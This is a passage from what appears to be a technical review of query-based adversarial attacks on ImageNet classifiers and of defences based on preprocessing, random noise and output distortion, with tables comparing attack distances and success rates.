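| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 | biased-gradient |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | biased-gradient |
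| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 | biased-gradient |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | biased-gradient |

With JPEG compression at quality 60, the preprocessing-aware attack finds adversarial examples at a sixth of the distance that the unaware attack does, and well below the distance for the classifier without JPEG. Someone who tested only the unaware attack would wrongly conclude that JPEG makes the classifier about two and a half times as robust.

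More queries do not close the gap between attacks that ignore the preprocessor and those that account for it. With nearest-neighbour resizing, targeted QEBA's distances stayed about 4.5 to 4.8 times those of the version that bypasses the preprocessor, at every query budget from 500 to 50,000. With JPEG at quality 60, the advantage of knowing the preprocessor grew from a factor of 1.1 at 500 queries to 2.5 beyond 10,000.

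Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack, and that even their least efficient preprocessor-aware attack beats all unaware ones. This holds for the large resizing steps. Behind bilinear resizing, aware Sign-OPT, the weakest of the three untargeted attacks, reached 9.1, against 25.5 for unaware HopSkipJump. With the crop, however, unaware HopSkipJump did better, reaching 4.2 against 5.8 for aware Sign-OPT.

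### Why some distances fall below 3.6

The aware distances for 4-bit rounding (3.1) and JPEG at quality 60 (1.5) are smaller than those for the classifier with no preprocessor. Aware distances also tend to shrink as the preprocessing gets coarser, while unaware distances grow. The experiments do not distinguish between several possible reasons for this.

Coarse preprocessing amplifies well-placed changes. For example, 4-bit rounding can turn a one-level change in a pixel's value into a change of 17 levels. The recovery step is good at finding such changes because it only has to push each pixel just past its rounding threshold. JPEG allows the same amplification when it rounds frequency coefficients.

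The preprocessing may also have reduced the ResNet-18's margins, as it probably did for Inception-v3 in the QuEry Attack tests. Smaller margins make it easier to reach some wrong class but do little to help an attacker reach a chosen one. The targeted results fit this for 4-bit rounding, where aware HopSkipJump needed a distance of 39.3, compared with 32.2 without a preprocessor. Behind JPEG, however, the targeted distance also fell, to 25.1. If the pipeline misclassifies some of the 1,000 random images without any attack, their distances of zero would lower the untargeted means further.

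*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compression makes classifiers more vulnerable to attack, based on white-box experiments that include ImageNet. Its attacks change the image after compression, so the changes don't have to survive it. The comparison is also hard to trust because the paper describes its perturbation budgets as identical with and without compression, but its default settings list 0.01 for the fast gradient sign method without compression and 0.02 after JPEG.

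The results rule out a large gain in robustness from rounding or JPEG against an untargeted attacker who knows about the preprocessing, but they do not show that JPEG at quality 60 makes this ResNet-18 less robust. All these distances are upper bounds, and the 3.6 is probably a loose one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance fell by nearly two thirds between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. A better attack on the bare classifier might well go below 1.5.

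### Working out the preprocessor from labels

An attacker usually has to identify the preprocessor before exploiting it. Sitawarin and colleagues guess the preprocessor and test each guess using a pair of nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently.

To make the pair, the attacker starts with two images that get different labels and mixes their pixels at random. The mixture then replaces one of the two images, depending on its label. The attacker repeats this until the images differ in a single pixel, then uses a similar search to narrow the difference in that pixel to 1/255. This takes about 40 queries in total. The two images are now almost identical but still have different labels, so nearly any further disturbance will push both to the same side of the boundary.

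The attacker now guesses a preprocessor, such as a crop to the central 224 × 224 pixels, and runs it offline. The attacker makes small random changes to both images, keeping only those that the guessed preprocessor would remove, which in this case are changes to the border. The attacker then submits both altered images. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same input as before, and both labels stay the same. If the real crop keeps some of the altered pixels, at least one label will probably change. The attacker repeats the test with new changes until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is about 1%.

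A crop guess that is too large also doesn't change the labels, because the altered pixels are still outside the real crop. The attacker can therefore halve the range of possible sizes with each test instead of trying every size.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, with ten random models for each experiment:

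| What the attacker has to identify | Mean queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any centre crop | 52.0 | 1.3 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 | 22.8 |
| Resizing, from a list of common sizes and methods | 48.7 | 6.8 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |

Even the 632 queries are about an eighth of the number the attack then uses on one image, and the attacker makes them only once. Keeping an ordinary preprocessor secret therefore gives very little protection. An unusual one is safer because the method can only identify a preprocessor that is on the attacker's list of guesses.

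### Where knowing the preprocessor helps less

Neural compressors, which use trained networks to encode and decode an image, resisted the attacks better than JPEG. With Hyperprior, the unaware distance was 25.1 and the aware distance was 15.8. Across the eight compressor settings that Sitawarin and colleagues tried, the aware distances ranged from 6.6 to 15.8, all well above 3.6.

This result may reflect the limits of the attack more than the robustness of the compressors. The biased-gradient attack assumes that preprocessing an image twice has the same effect as preprocessing it once, which is not true of neural compressors. Their gradients also take so much computation that Sitawarin and colleagues cut the recovery search from ten attempts to three. With white-box access, Räber and colleagues found that Hyperprior's apparent robustness came from gradient masking and that adaptive attacks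 defeated it. Some of the 15.8 therefore probably comes from obscurity rather than robustness.

The size of the original image also matters. When bilinear resizing shrinks a 256 × 256 image to 224 × 224, the bypassing attack reaches 6.1, which is worse than the 5.1 of an attack that uses no information about the preprocessing. The bypassing attack looks for a small change to the resized image, but at this ratio neighbouring output pixels share input pixels, so fine patterns in the resized image probably need large, opposing changes in the original. The biased-gradient attack, which measures distance on the original image throughout, reaches 3.4.

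Real pipelines chain several steps, and the gains from preprocessor-aware attacks were less impressive there. Targeted QEBA needed a distance of 19.1 without a preprocessor. With resizing from 1,024 to 256, a crop to 224 and rounding to 8 bits, the unaware version needed 122.4 and the aware version 97.9. Replacing the rounding with JPEG at quality 60 raised these to 283.1 and 153.7. Sitawarin and colleagues describe their aware attacks as recovering the full strength of an attack on the bare classifier. The results for single steps mostly support that claim, but the results for these chains do not. The first chain is close to what an ordinary photo upload goes through. It is unclear how much further a better aware attack could reduce these distances.

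### Tuning, and a warning about default settings

An attack's settings can matter as much as its knowledge of the preprocessor. Against 8-bit rounding, which every ordinary image file imposes, HopSkipJump with no knowledge of the rounding reached 29.1 at its default setting and 5.0 at its best one. Knowledge of the rounding lowered this only slightly further, to 3.9.

Sitawarin and colleagues call the setting they tuned a step size, but in HopSkipJump's published code the parameter with the same symbol scales the probe size. At the default, when the image is at a distance of 10 from the photograph, a typical probe moves each value by less than a thousandth of a level. If the classifier rounds its input, the label can change only where some value crosses a rounding threshold, so the search for the boundary stops with at least one value right at its threshold. Tiny probes push that value back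 and forth across the threshold without changing how the others round, so the estimated direction describes only one value out of 150,528. The best setting for unaware attacks on 4-bit rounding was 10,000 times the default, which makes a typical probe about 4 levels.

Chen and colleagues concluded that HopSkipJump works despite non-differentiability. They tested it on 28 × 28 handwritten digits that were converted to pure black and white before classification. With the threshold at mid-grey, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 in 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at a median of 5 after 25,000. Their conclusion also holds for ImageNet, but only if the attack uses suitable probes.

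Preprocessing-aware attacks need tuning just as much. Behind JPEG at quality 60, the biased-gradient attack's distance was 22.2 at the default setting and 1.5 at the best. An evaluator who ran it only at the default setting would have greatly underestimated the attack.

### Newer label-only attacks

Several later studies report that preprocessing stops label-only attacks, but most tested it on adversarial examples that were already finished. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found Boundary Attack ineffective against bit-depth reduction, median smoothing and JPEG, and HopSkipJump weaker against median smoothing and JPEG than against bit-depth reduction. Success rates were 100% before each defence, which suggests that the preprocessing was applied after the attack had finished. These attacks stop as close to the decision boundary as they can, so almost any later change to the image may push it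 back across. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) likewise made its examples on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and preprocessed them afterwards. Its own attack kept a success rate of 65.40% under JPEG, higher than the label-only attacks it was compared with. Neither study shows how well an attack would do if it could query the whole pipeline.

The strongest recent label-only attacks under an ℓ∞ budget work differently from HopSkipJump. RayS, from 2020, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs in blocks and keeps a flip if the image then becomes misclassified at a smaller radius. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added a way to find a good first set of signs for targeted attacks, using altered photographs of the target class. Against DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with a generous budget of 0.2 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay reached the target class on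 40.2% of images and HopSkipJump on 35.5%. In untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.2%, though plain RayS did about as well as GuidedRay, at 93.4%.

Yuan and colleagues tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks but no preprocessors. There is reason to expect rounding and cropping to hinder these attacks less. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing discarded pixels does not reduce how much the other pixels can change, and a change of 0.03 with the right sign moves 16 of every 17 clean pixel values across their nearest 4-bit threshold. Nobody seems to have tested this on ImageNet. The same experiment with JPEG would be even more informative, because the effect of compression on blocks of flipped signs is harder to predict.

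## Random preprocessing and noisy answers

A classifier that preprocesses images with JPEG compression or a fixed crop always gives the same image the same scores. Other pipelines alter each image at random before classifying it, or add noise to the scores, so two identical queries get different answers. Query attacks compare answers, and this randomness prevents the attacker from telling whether a difference comes from their own change to the image or from chance.

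### Randomness and non-differentiability

Many proposed defences combine the two, but either can occur alone:

| | Same output every time | Random output |
|---|---|---|
| Usable derivative | plain network | random resizing and padding |
| No usable derivative | JPEG | total variation minimisation with randomly dropped pixels |

Random resizing and padding resizes the image slightly and places it at a random position in a larger frame. Like a random crop, it is differentiable once its random choices are fixed. A query attacker has no access to derivatives anyway, but the randomness affects every comparison the attacker makes.

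### Noise in a gradient estimate

Suppose each answer contains an independent random error with standard deviation s. A two-sided finite difference subtracts one answer from another, which gives an error of √2 · s, and then divides by 2σ, where σ is the probe size. If the attacker repeats each query r times and averages the answers, the error in the slope is

error = s / (σ · √(2r))

Suppose that s is 0.01 and that the gradient has a length of 2, so the slope along a random direction is typically about 2:

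| Probe size (σ) | Typical difference in loss | Noise in that difference | Error in the slope | Error with 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

With the small probe, the noise is more than three times the size of the signal. Making the probe ten times larger improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as averaging 100 repeats and needs no extra queries, provided the loss stays nearly linear over that distance. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) finds the same dependence on the ratio of noise to probe size for NES.

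Repeating queries is a poor way to improve a gradient estimate. An estimate from random directions is already inaccurate because it uses so few of them, and new directions reduce both kinds of error. When the number of directions is far below the number of image values, noise multiplies the number of directions needed by

1 + s² / (2σ²‖g‖²)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. In the example, this factor is 13.5 for the small probe and 1.125 for the large one. Ten repeats of every query would reduce the small probe's factor to 2.25, but each direction would then take ten times as many queries, so the total cost would be 22.5 times that of an attack without noise.

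If the pipeline instead adds Gaussian noise of size ν to the image, the loss varies by about ν‖g‖. The length of the gradient then cancels, and the factor becomes 1 + ν²/(2σ²). For ν = 0.02 (about 5 levels out of 255), the factor is 201 with a probe size of σ = 0.001 and 3 with σ = 0.01.

### Noise in a random search

A search attack must decide whether to keep each change. If a change really lowers the margin loss by 0.01, and each answer again has an error of 0.01, the attacker wrongly rejects the change 24% of the time. Averaging ten answers for each image cuts this to 1.3%. Repeats are more useful here than in a gradient estimate because each decision depends on a single comparison. Larger changes help too. If the change lowers the loss by 0.05, the attacker wrongly rejects it only 0.02% of the time, even without repeats.

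Square Attack compares each new image with the lowest loss measured so far, so a score that is low by chance can make it reject better images. If the current image has a true loss of 0.90 but happened to score 0.88, an image with a true loss of 0.89 has only a 16% chance of scoring lower. The attacker can avoid this by submitting the current image again for each comparison, which doubles the number of queries.

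### Expectation over transformation

An adversarial example against a random pipeline has to work on most of the pipeline's random draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore minimises the average loss over those draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a white-box attacker can draw several versions of the preprocessor, differentiate through each and average the results. A query attacker averages the scores from repeated queries, or takes a majority vote if the pipeline returns only labels.

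Uesato and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, using ImageNet and ε = 2/255. The defence's designers had attacked it by building one adversarial image against 21 fixed combinations of size and position, and the pipeline kept 36% accuracy under that attack. Uesato and colleagues instead drew a new combination at every gradient step, which reduced accuracy to about 1%. They did not need many draws per step, because the random differences average out over successive steps.

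They had gradients, however, so the result proves that the adversarial examples exist but not that a black-box attacker can find them with a practical number of queries. The P-RGF experiments are better evidence on that point, because with a larger perturbation budget the best version of that attack defeated this defence on most images within 10,000 queries.

GenAttack used the query version of EOT against total variation minimisation on CIFAR-10, submitting every candidate image 32 times and averaging the fitness values. This reduces the noise by a factor of √32, or 5.7. The attack reached a 70% success rate with a generous perturbation budget of 0.15 and a median of 5,888 candidates, or 188,416 queries. An image counted as a success only if the pipeline assigned it to the target class three times in a row. This check is sensible but not strict, since an image that works 80% of the time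 would pass about half the time. Without retraining, the network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80% to 40% under the defence.

### Small noise added to the image

Defenders don't need to disturb the image that much. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding weak Gaussian noise to every submitted image, which takes one line of code. They were following up a benchmark by Dong and colleagues that had found randomised defences the most effective kind against query attacks. They tested the idea on a ResNet-50 with 250 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 budget of 5 and 20,000 queries per image:

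| Preprocessing | Accuracy without an attack | HopSkipJump's success rate | Average success rate of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 76.10% | 32.4% | 29.5% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 75.47% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.26% | 16.0% | 22.5% |

Adding noise stops most attacks and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, but some of these attacks use very small probes, which may make the defense look stronger than it is. HopSkipJump's default probe typically moves each pixel by less than a thousandth of a level, while noise of 0.001 moves it by about a quarter of a level. Byun and colleagues mention that an attacker could use larger probes, but they object that this makes the estimate less accurate, and they tested repeated queries instead.

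In that test, on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01, HopSkipJump submitted each image several times and took the most common label:

| Total queries | No repeats | With repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 per image) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 per image) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 per image) |

At 200,000 queries, the attack with repeats is well ahead of the one without and still improving. Byun and colleagues' conclusion that repeats take too many queries to be of much use is true at 10,000 queries but not at 200,000.

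They also argue that averaging any number of queries would not recover the network's true output. Their example is the function xᵀx, the sum of the squared pixel values. With noise of 0.01 on a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 pixel values, the function's average is too high by 150,528 × 0.01², or about 15. But this error is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two of them. A real network's error would vary from image to image, but this matters less than it seems because the attacker is trying to fool the noisy pipeline, and the average describes that pipeline's behaviour.

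An attacker can avoid much of the noise by computing gradients on another model. Byun and colleagues found that input noise alone could not effectively stop Subspace Attack, which uses this approach. With adversarial training added, the success rate fell from 100% to 42.4%, and many of the remaining successes were images that the defended network already misclassified before the attack.

### Tuning the attack to the noise

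Qin, Fan, Zha and Wu studied the same defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and concluded that its strength depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe. They tested repeats on ImageNet with noise of 0.02, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 for all the attacks below except SimBA, and 10,000 queries in total. The table gives success rates:

| Attack | 1 query per image | 5 | 10 |
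|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| Bandit | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| SimBA (ℓ2) | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.1% |
| Square Attack | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

Repeating queries helps Square Attack but not NES, as the calculations predict. It also helps the bandit attack, even though that attack estimates a gradient like NES, possibly because it updates after every pair of queries.

In this test, NES used a probe of 0.001, one-twentieth the size of the noise. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the probe and the number of repeats against a ResNet-50, NES succeeded on 75.5% of images and Square Attack, the strongest attack, on 89.9%. Successful Square Attacks took a mean of 81.5 queries, only slightly more than the 76.5 needed without noise. The noise lowered the network's accuracy on unattacked images from 74.9% to 73.0%.

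Attackers cannot enlarge the probe indefinitely. Increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender can exploit this limit by training the network to tolerate stronger noise. Adding noise of 0.05 to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%, but reduced ordinary accuracy from 61.6% to 58.15%.

Qin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often noise misleads a search attack. But a defender needs a lower limit, which would guarantee that the attack is misled at least that often.

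### Noise added to the scores

A service can also leave the image unchanged and add noise to its answer. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to the class probabilities. On 100 ImageNet images, the success rate of NES fell from 100% to 73% with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, and to 2% with a standard deviation of 0.1.

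Noise this strong can change the predicted class. Khan and colleagues give a formula for the most noise a service can add without exceeding a chosen error rate, but it mistakenly divides by the noise's variance instead of its standard deviation. If the top two probabilities differ by 0.2 and the allowed chance of swapping them is 1%, the printed formula gives a maximum standard deviation of about 0.21. Noise at that level would swap them 25% of the time, and the correct maximum is 0.06.

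Khan and colleagues also let ZOO average up to 100 answers, but this did not help, although averaging did defeat the defence for a white-box attacker. Probe size could explain the difference. With ZOO's usual probe of about 0.0001, noise of 0.001 causes an error of 7 in each slope estimate. Averaging 100 repeats still leaves an error of 0.7, probably far more than the effect of any single pixel. Square Attack makes larger changes and does much better. When Javeri and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a ResNet-50's raw scores, Square Attack still succeeded on 83.52% of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries.

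### Dashed Line Defense

Two defences from 2026 distort the scores systematically instead of adding noise to them. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, change the reported margin between the top two classes while keeping the predicted class the same. They divide the margin's range into intervals of length τ and each interval into narrow stripes. If the true margin lies a distance a above the start of its interval, the service reports

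start + hτ + (1 − h)a, in every other stripe

start + hτ − ha, in the stripes between

In the first case, an image closer to misclassification gets a lower reported margin, as it should. In the second, it gets a higher one. With the default values, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, this gives:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.53 |
| 0.80 | 2.36 |
| 0.66 | 1.60 |
| 0.40 | 1.68 |

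A search gets stuck at 0.90 because every smaller positive margin appears worse than 1.53. It can then progress only through a change large enough to cause a misclassification immediately. A search stuck in a higher interval can also progress by jumping to the interval below.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also adapted the attack in three ways. It could accept worse images at a fixed rate, accept them less and less often (simulated annealing), or switch between lowering and raising the loss whenever progress stopped. The last tactic targets AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), a 2022 defence that reverses the slope of the reported loss over parts of its range. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 after each attack:

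| Attack | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | AAA, sine version | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Accepts worse images at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Switches direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Fu and colleagues take 60.9%, the lowest figure in the last column, as their defence's performance against an adaptive attacker. This figure is a poor measure of how much protection the defence gives, because it comes from simulated annealing, a very weak attack. Simulated annealing leaves even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack reduces it to 1.6%.

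A much stronger reply is also available, because an attacker can use the published formulas to tell which of the two produced an answer, which Fu and colleagues write is impossible. With the default values, a reported margin between 0 and 1.8 always comes from the second formula, and one between 1.8 and 6 from the first. An attacker who sees 1.53 can calculate (1.8 − 1.53)/0.3 = 0.90, and one who sees 2.36 can calculate (2.36 − 1.8)/0.7 = 0.80. The same method works in every interval and for the defence's randomised version. It requires only τ and h, not the positions of the stripes.

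A service could keep these two numbers secret, but an attacker could try different values until the recovered margins changed smoothly from one image to the next. The ordinary Square Attack should then work about as well as it does on the undefended network. Fu and colleagues did not test any tactic that exploits this weakness.

Their figures for input noise also differ from other groups' results. With noise of 0.01, the WideResNet-50 kept 46.4% accuracy after 2,500 queries. Javeri and colleagues used the same noise and perturbation budget on a ResNet-50, and Square Attack succeeded on 83.49% of images within 1,000 queries. The networks differ, but the groups may also have counted successes differently. A random pipeline can misclassify an image once and then classify it correctly, so an attack looks stronger if it stops at the first wrong answer than if its images must be misclassified again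 in a second test.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues' defence is also deterministic. For each query, it uses the network's derivatives to choose altered probabilities that should lead the attacker in a bad direction. The predicted class stays the same, and the changes to the probabilities can total at most 0.5 before a final rescaling. On ImageNet, the defence optimises only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. It adds about 15% to the time per query.

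Javeri and colleagues tested the defense on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. On a ResNet-50, it reduced the bandit attack's success rate from 87.05% to 35.65%, compared with 45.56% under input noise and 37.94% under AAA. On ViT-B/16, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.74%.

They also ran two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16:

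| Defence | Averaging ten answers | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the raw scores by a random factor. Pendulum is designed to learn and exploit the pattern in a defence's answers, and can reverse direction when progress stops. Javeri and colleagues report a worst-case attack success rate of 30.12% for gradient confusion, but the ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.83% of images with the same network, so the adaptive attack was not a demanding test. Averaging repeated answers could not have helped, because a deterministic defence always gives the same answer to the same image.

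The explanation for the defence's success is also incomplete. On ten ImageNet images, the reported gradient often pointed about 50 degrees away from the true one. An attacker who followed it would still lower the true loss, since the angle is below 90 degrees. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, so a gradient estimator would need about 2.4 times as many directions (1/0.64²). A random search with small steps would misjudge about 28% of its steps. These effects are modest, so much of the protection may come from something else, such as sudden jumps in the reported scores between similar images.

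Because this defence and Dashed Line Defense both preserve the predicted class, neither affects a label-only attack. In Byun and colleagues' tests on an undefended ResNet-50, the label-only attack HopSkipJump succeeded on 64.0% of images with 5,000 queries and 99.6% with 20,000. Even a perfect version of either defence could therefore only force attackers to use slower, label-only attacks. That would still help a service that can enforce a limit of 1,000 queries.

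### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification uses much stronger noise than the other defences and then tries to repair the image. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, usually in order to generate new ones. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, use one as a preprocessor:

1. Scale the submitted image down slightly and add Gaussian noise much larger than the attacker's changes.
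2. Use the network to estimate the noise, and remove part of it.
3. Add a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is clean, then classify it.

Step 1 must add enough noise to destroy the attacker's changes, but not so much that the model produces a picture of something else. On CIFAR-10, Blau and colleagues started 140 steps from a clean image and moved ten steps at a time, so every query required about 14 passes through the diffusion model before classification.

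The procedure is random and has many steps, which makes it hard to differentiate through, so early evaluations may have overestimated its robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure, a well-known version, kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation but only 16.8% in a later one that controlled the randomness. The lower figure doesn't directly apply to query attacks, because an attacker who can fix the random draws has a much easier task than one who can't predict them.

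Evaluating these defences takes a lot of computation, which limits how thoroughly anyone can test them. *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 random draws in its adaptive attacks and measures robust accuracy on only 512 images. Räber and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD through a diffusion purifier on 64 correctly classified images, which took two data-centre GPUs two days. Accuracy varied randomly between steps, with an average of 28.1% over the second half of the attack and a minimum of 21.9%, a difference of about four images.

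Query attacks are even less practical here, since each of their thousands of queries needs many passes through the diffusion model, and published results on ImageNet are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies the internal representation of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, instead of the pixels. One version, CLIPure-Cos, averaged only 3.56% accuracy over 13 datasets under Square Attack at ε = 8/255, about the same as CLIP without a defence. CLIPure-Diff, which uses a diffusion model, resisted Square Attack, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Nearly every image therefore still had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but the defence made it hard to find with queries.

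## How to read robustness measured on ImageNet

The 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues ran several query attacks on eight ImageNet pipelines. It is a good case for working out how much of a measured result is due to the defence and how much to the attack's settings.

### The 2019 benchmark

The eight pipelines are the two best-known non-differentiable preprocessors, two randomized ones, three specially trained networks and an undefended Inception-v3. The preprocessors all pass their output to that same Inception-v3.

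| Pipeline | Kind of defence | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | none | 78.0% |
| JPEG | preprocessing | 77.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | random preprocessing | 77.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | training | 73.5% |
| Feature denoising (ResNet-152) | adversarial training and extra layers | 64.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | preprocessing | 61.8% |
| RandMix | random preprocessing with a provable guarantee | 52.4% |
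| Adversarial logit pairing (ResNet-50) | training | 49.0% |

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images. NES, SPSA and NATTACK used the classifier's scores and kept changes within an ℓ∞ budget. Two label-only attacks, the boundary attack and one based on an evolution strategy, searched for the smallest ℓ2 change. Dong and colleagues state a limit of 20,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and report using the same settings for ImageNet.

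The results are curves that plot accuracy against either the perturbation budget or the number of queries. For the query curves, the budget is fixed at 16/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and at a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels for ℓ2 attacks. Curves are useful because the ranking of two defences can change with the budget or the number of queries. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network, TRADES, did better than another under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05 and worse at 0.15, so one of them would have looked clearly better in a table for either budget alone.

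The curves also start at different heights, because bit-depth reduction lowers accuracy by 16 points before any attack. Success rates do not reflect this loss. Suppose an attack reduced accuracy to 40% both for the undefended network and for the one with bit-depth reduction. Its success rate would be 49% against the first and 35% against the second, although both would classify the same number of images correctly.

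Feature denoising did best under white-box attack. Under query attacks, the two random preprocessors kept the highest accuracy in most cases. JPEG and bit-depth reduction improved robustness slightly overall, and sometimes much more against query attacks. Because these two methods are so simple, Dong and colleagues suggested combining them with other defences. They attributed the success of the random preprocessors to unpredictable answers, which make estimated gradients and search directions unreliable.

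Dong and colleagues adapted the white-box attacks in this benchmark to each defence, using BPDA where gradients were missing and averaging gradients where they were random. But they kept the query attacks' parameters the same for every defence and left the effect of those parameters to future work.

### How much the settings explain

NES and SPSA used a probe size of 0.001 and 100 directions per step. Each step took 200 queries, so 20,000 queries allowed 100 steps. On Inception-v3, which has 268,203 input values, a gradient estimate from 100 directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient.

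Each step moves every value by 15% of the budget, using only the signs of the estimate. If all the slopes are equally steep, about 50.8% of the signs are right, and a step lowers the loss by about 1.5% as much as a white-box step of the same size. One hundred steps therefore achieve, at best, what a single white-box step of 0.23 times the budget would:

- At a budget of 16/255, this is a white-box step of 3.7/255, which should be plenty against an undefended network.
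- At 2/255, it is a step of less than half a level. Most images would probably survive it on any network. This fits the result of Uesato and colleagues, whose undefended ResNet-50 kept 29% accuracy at this budget after more than seven times as many queries.
- At 16/255 behind 4-bit rounding, the small probe registers on only about 3% of randomly placed pixel values, which reduces the step from 3.7/255 to about 0.6/255.

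These figures are rough because they ignore clipping and curvature, but they suggest that the query limit and the small probe together weaken the attack more than either does alone. Twenty thousand queries are somewhat more than the attack needs against the undefended network at 16/255, but the small probe eliminates that margin once there is rounding. SPSA might not even have moved away from a clean 8-bit photograph, because the benchmark's update rule has no random start, though resizing the photographs beforehand would have helped.

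For JPEG, the CIFAR-10 results complicate this explanation. With the same probe size and query limit, NES and SPSA each reduced accuracy with JPEG to 2.1% at 8/255, and NATTACK reduced it to zero, so the probes evidently did affect the classifier's output. NES and SPSA needed a median change of 0.001 with JPEG, compared with 0.003 to 0.004 without it. An adapted white-box attack on JPEG needed 0.008.

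Rounding to the nearest level would have erased a change of 0.001. If the program dropped the fraction instead, it would have turned a small downward change into a full level, or 0.0039, which is about what the undefended network needed. The distances measured with JPEG would then understate the change that reached the encoder, and JPEG would look weaker on CIFAR-10 than it was. The same conversion would also help the probes have an effect on ImageNet, but the estimates would still be much less accurate because the images have 87 times as many values.

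The best evidence on random defences also comes from CIFAR-10. Random self-ensemble (RSE) adds noise inside the network and averages its predictions. At 8/255 it kept the following accuracy:

| Attack on RSE | What the attacker used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| NES | scores, probe of 0.001 | 79.7% |
| SPSA | scores, probe of 0.001 | 78.7% |
| NATTACK | scores, much wider draws | 48.6% |
| Iterated gradient steps | the whole model, with averaged gradients | 23.5% |

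The white-box result means that at least 55 points of RSE's accuracy under NES and SPSA came from the attacks' failure to find adversarial examples that exist. With the same query limit, NATTACK lowered the accuracy by more than half of that amount. It differs from NES in several ways, so the wider draws may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result agrees with later experiments on noisy inputs, in which tuning the probe made NES far more effective.

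The label-only curves have a similar problem. Both label-only attacks ran with their default settings. In the low-frequency experiments, the boundary attack needed coarse noise to make any progress when the classifier preprocessed images with JPEG compression or 3-bit rounding. With that noise, it reached a perturbation about as large as the ℓ2 budget used for the benchmark's query curves.

The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that JPEG, rounding and randomness stop untuned attacks limited to 20,000 queries. It is unclear how much protection would remain against tuned attacks, because no run varied the probe size. A direct test would be to remeasure the ImageNet curves with a probe size of 0.01 and everything else unchanged.

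### Why headline results do not line up

Papers often cite one attack's result against JPEG beside another's, as if the two had measured the same thing. The experiments on ImageNet differ in nearly everything except the name of the preprocessor:

| Attack on a JPEG pipeline | Goal | Perturbation budget | Query limit | What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | any wrong class | 2/255 | 1,638,400 | scores | 0% accuracy |
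| GenAttack | random target | 0.15, about 38/255 | 1,000,000 | scores | 89% success |
| QuEry Attack | any wrong class | 6/255 | 84,000 | scores | 99.5% success |
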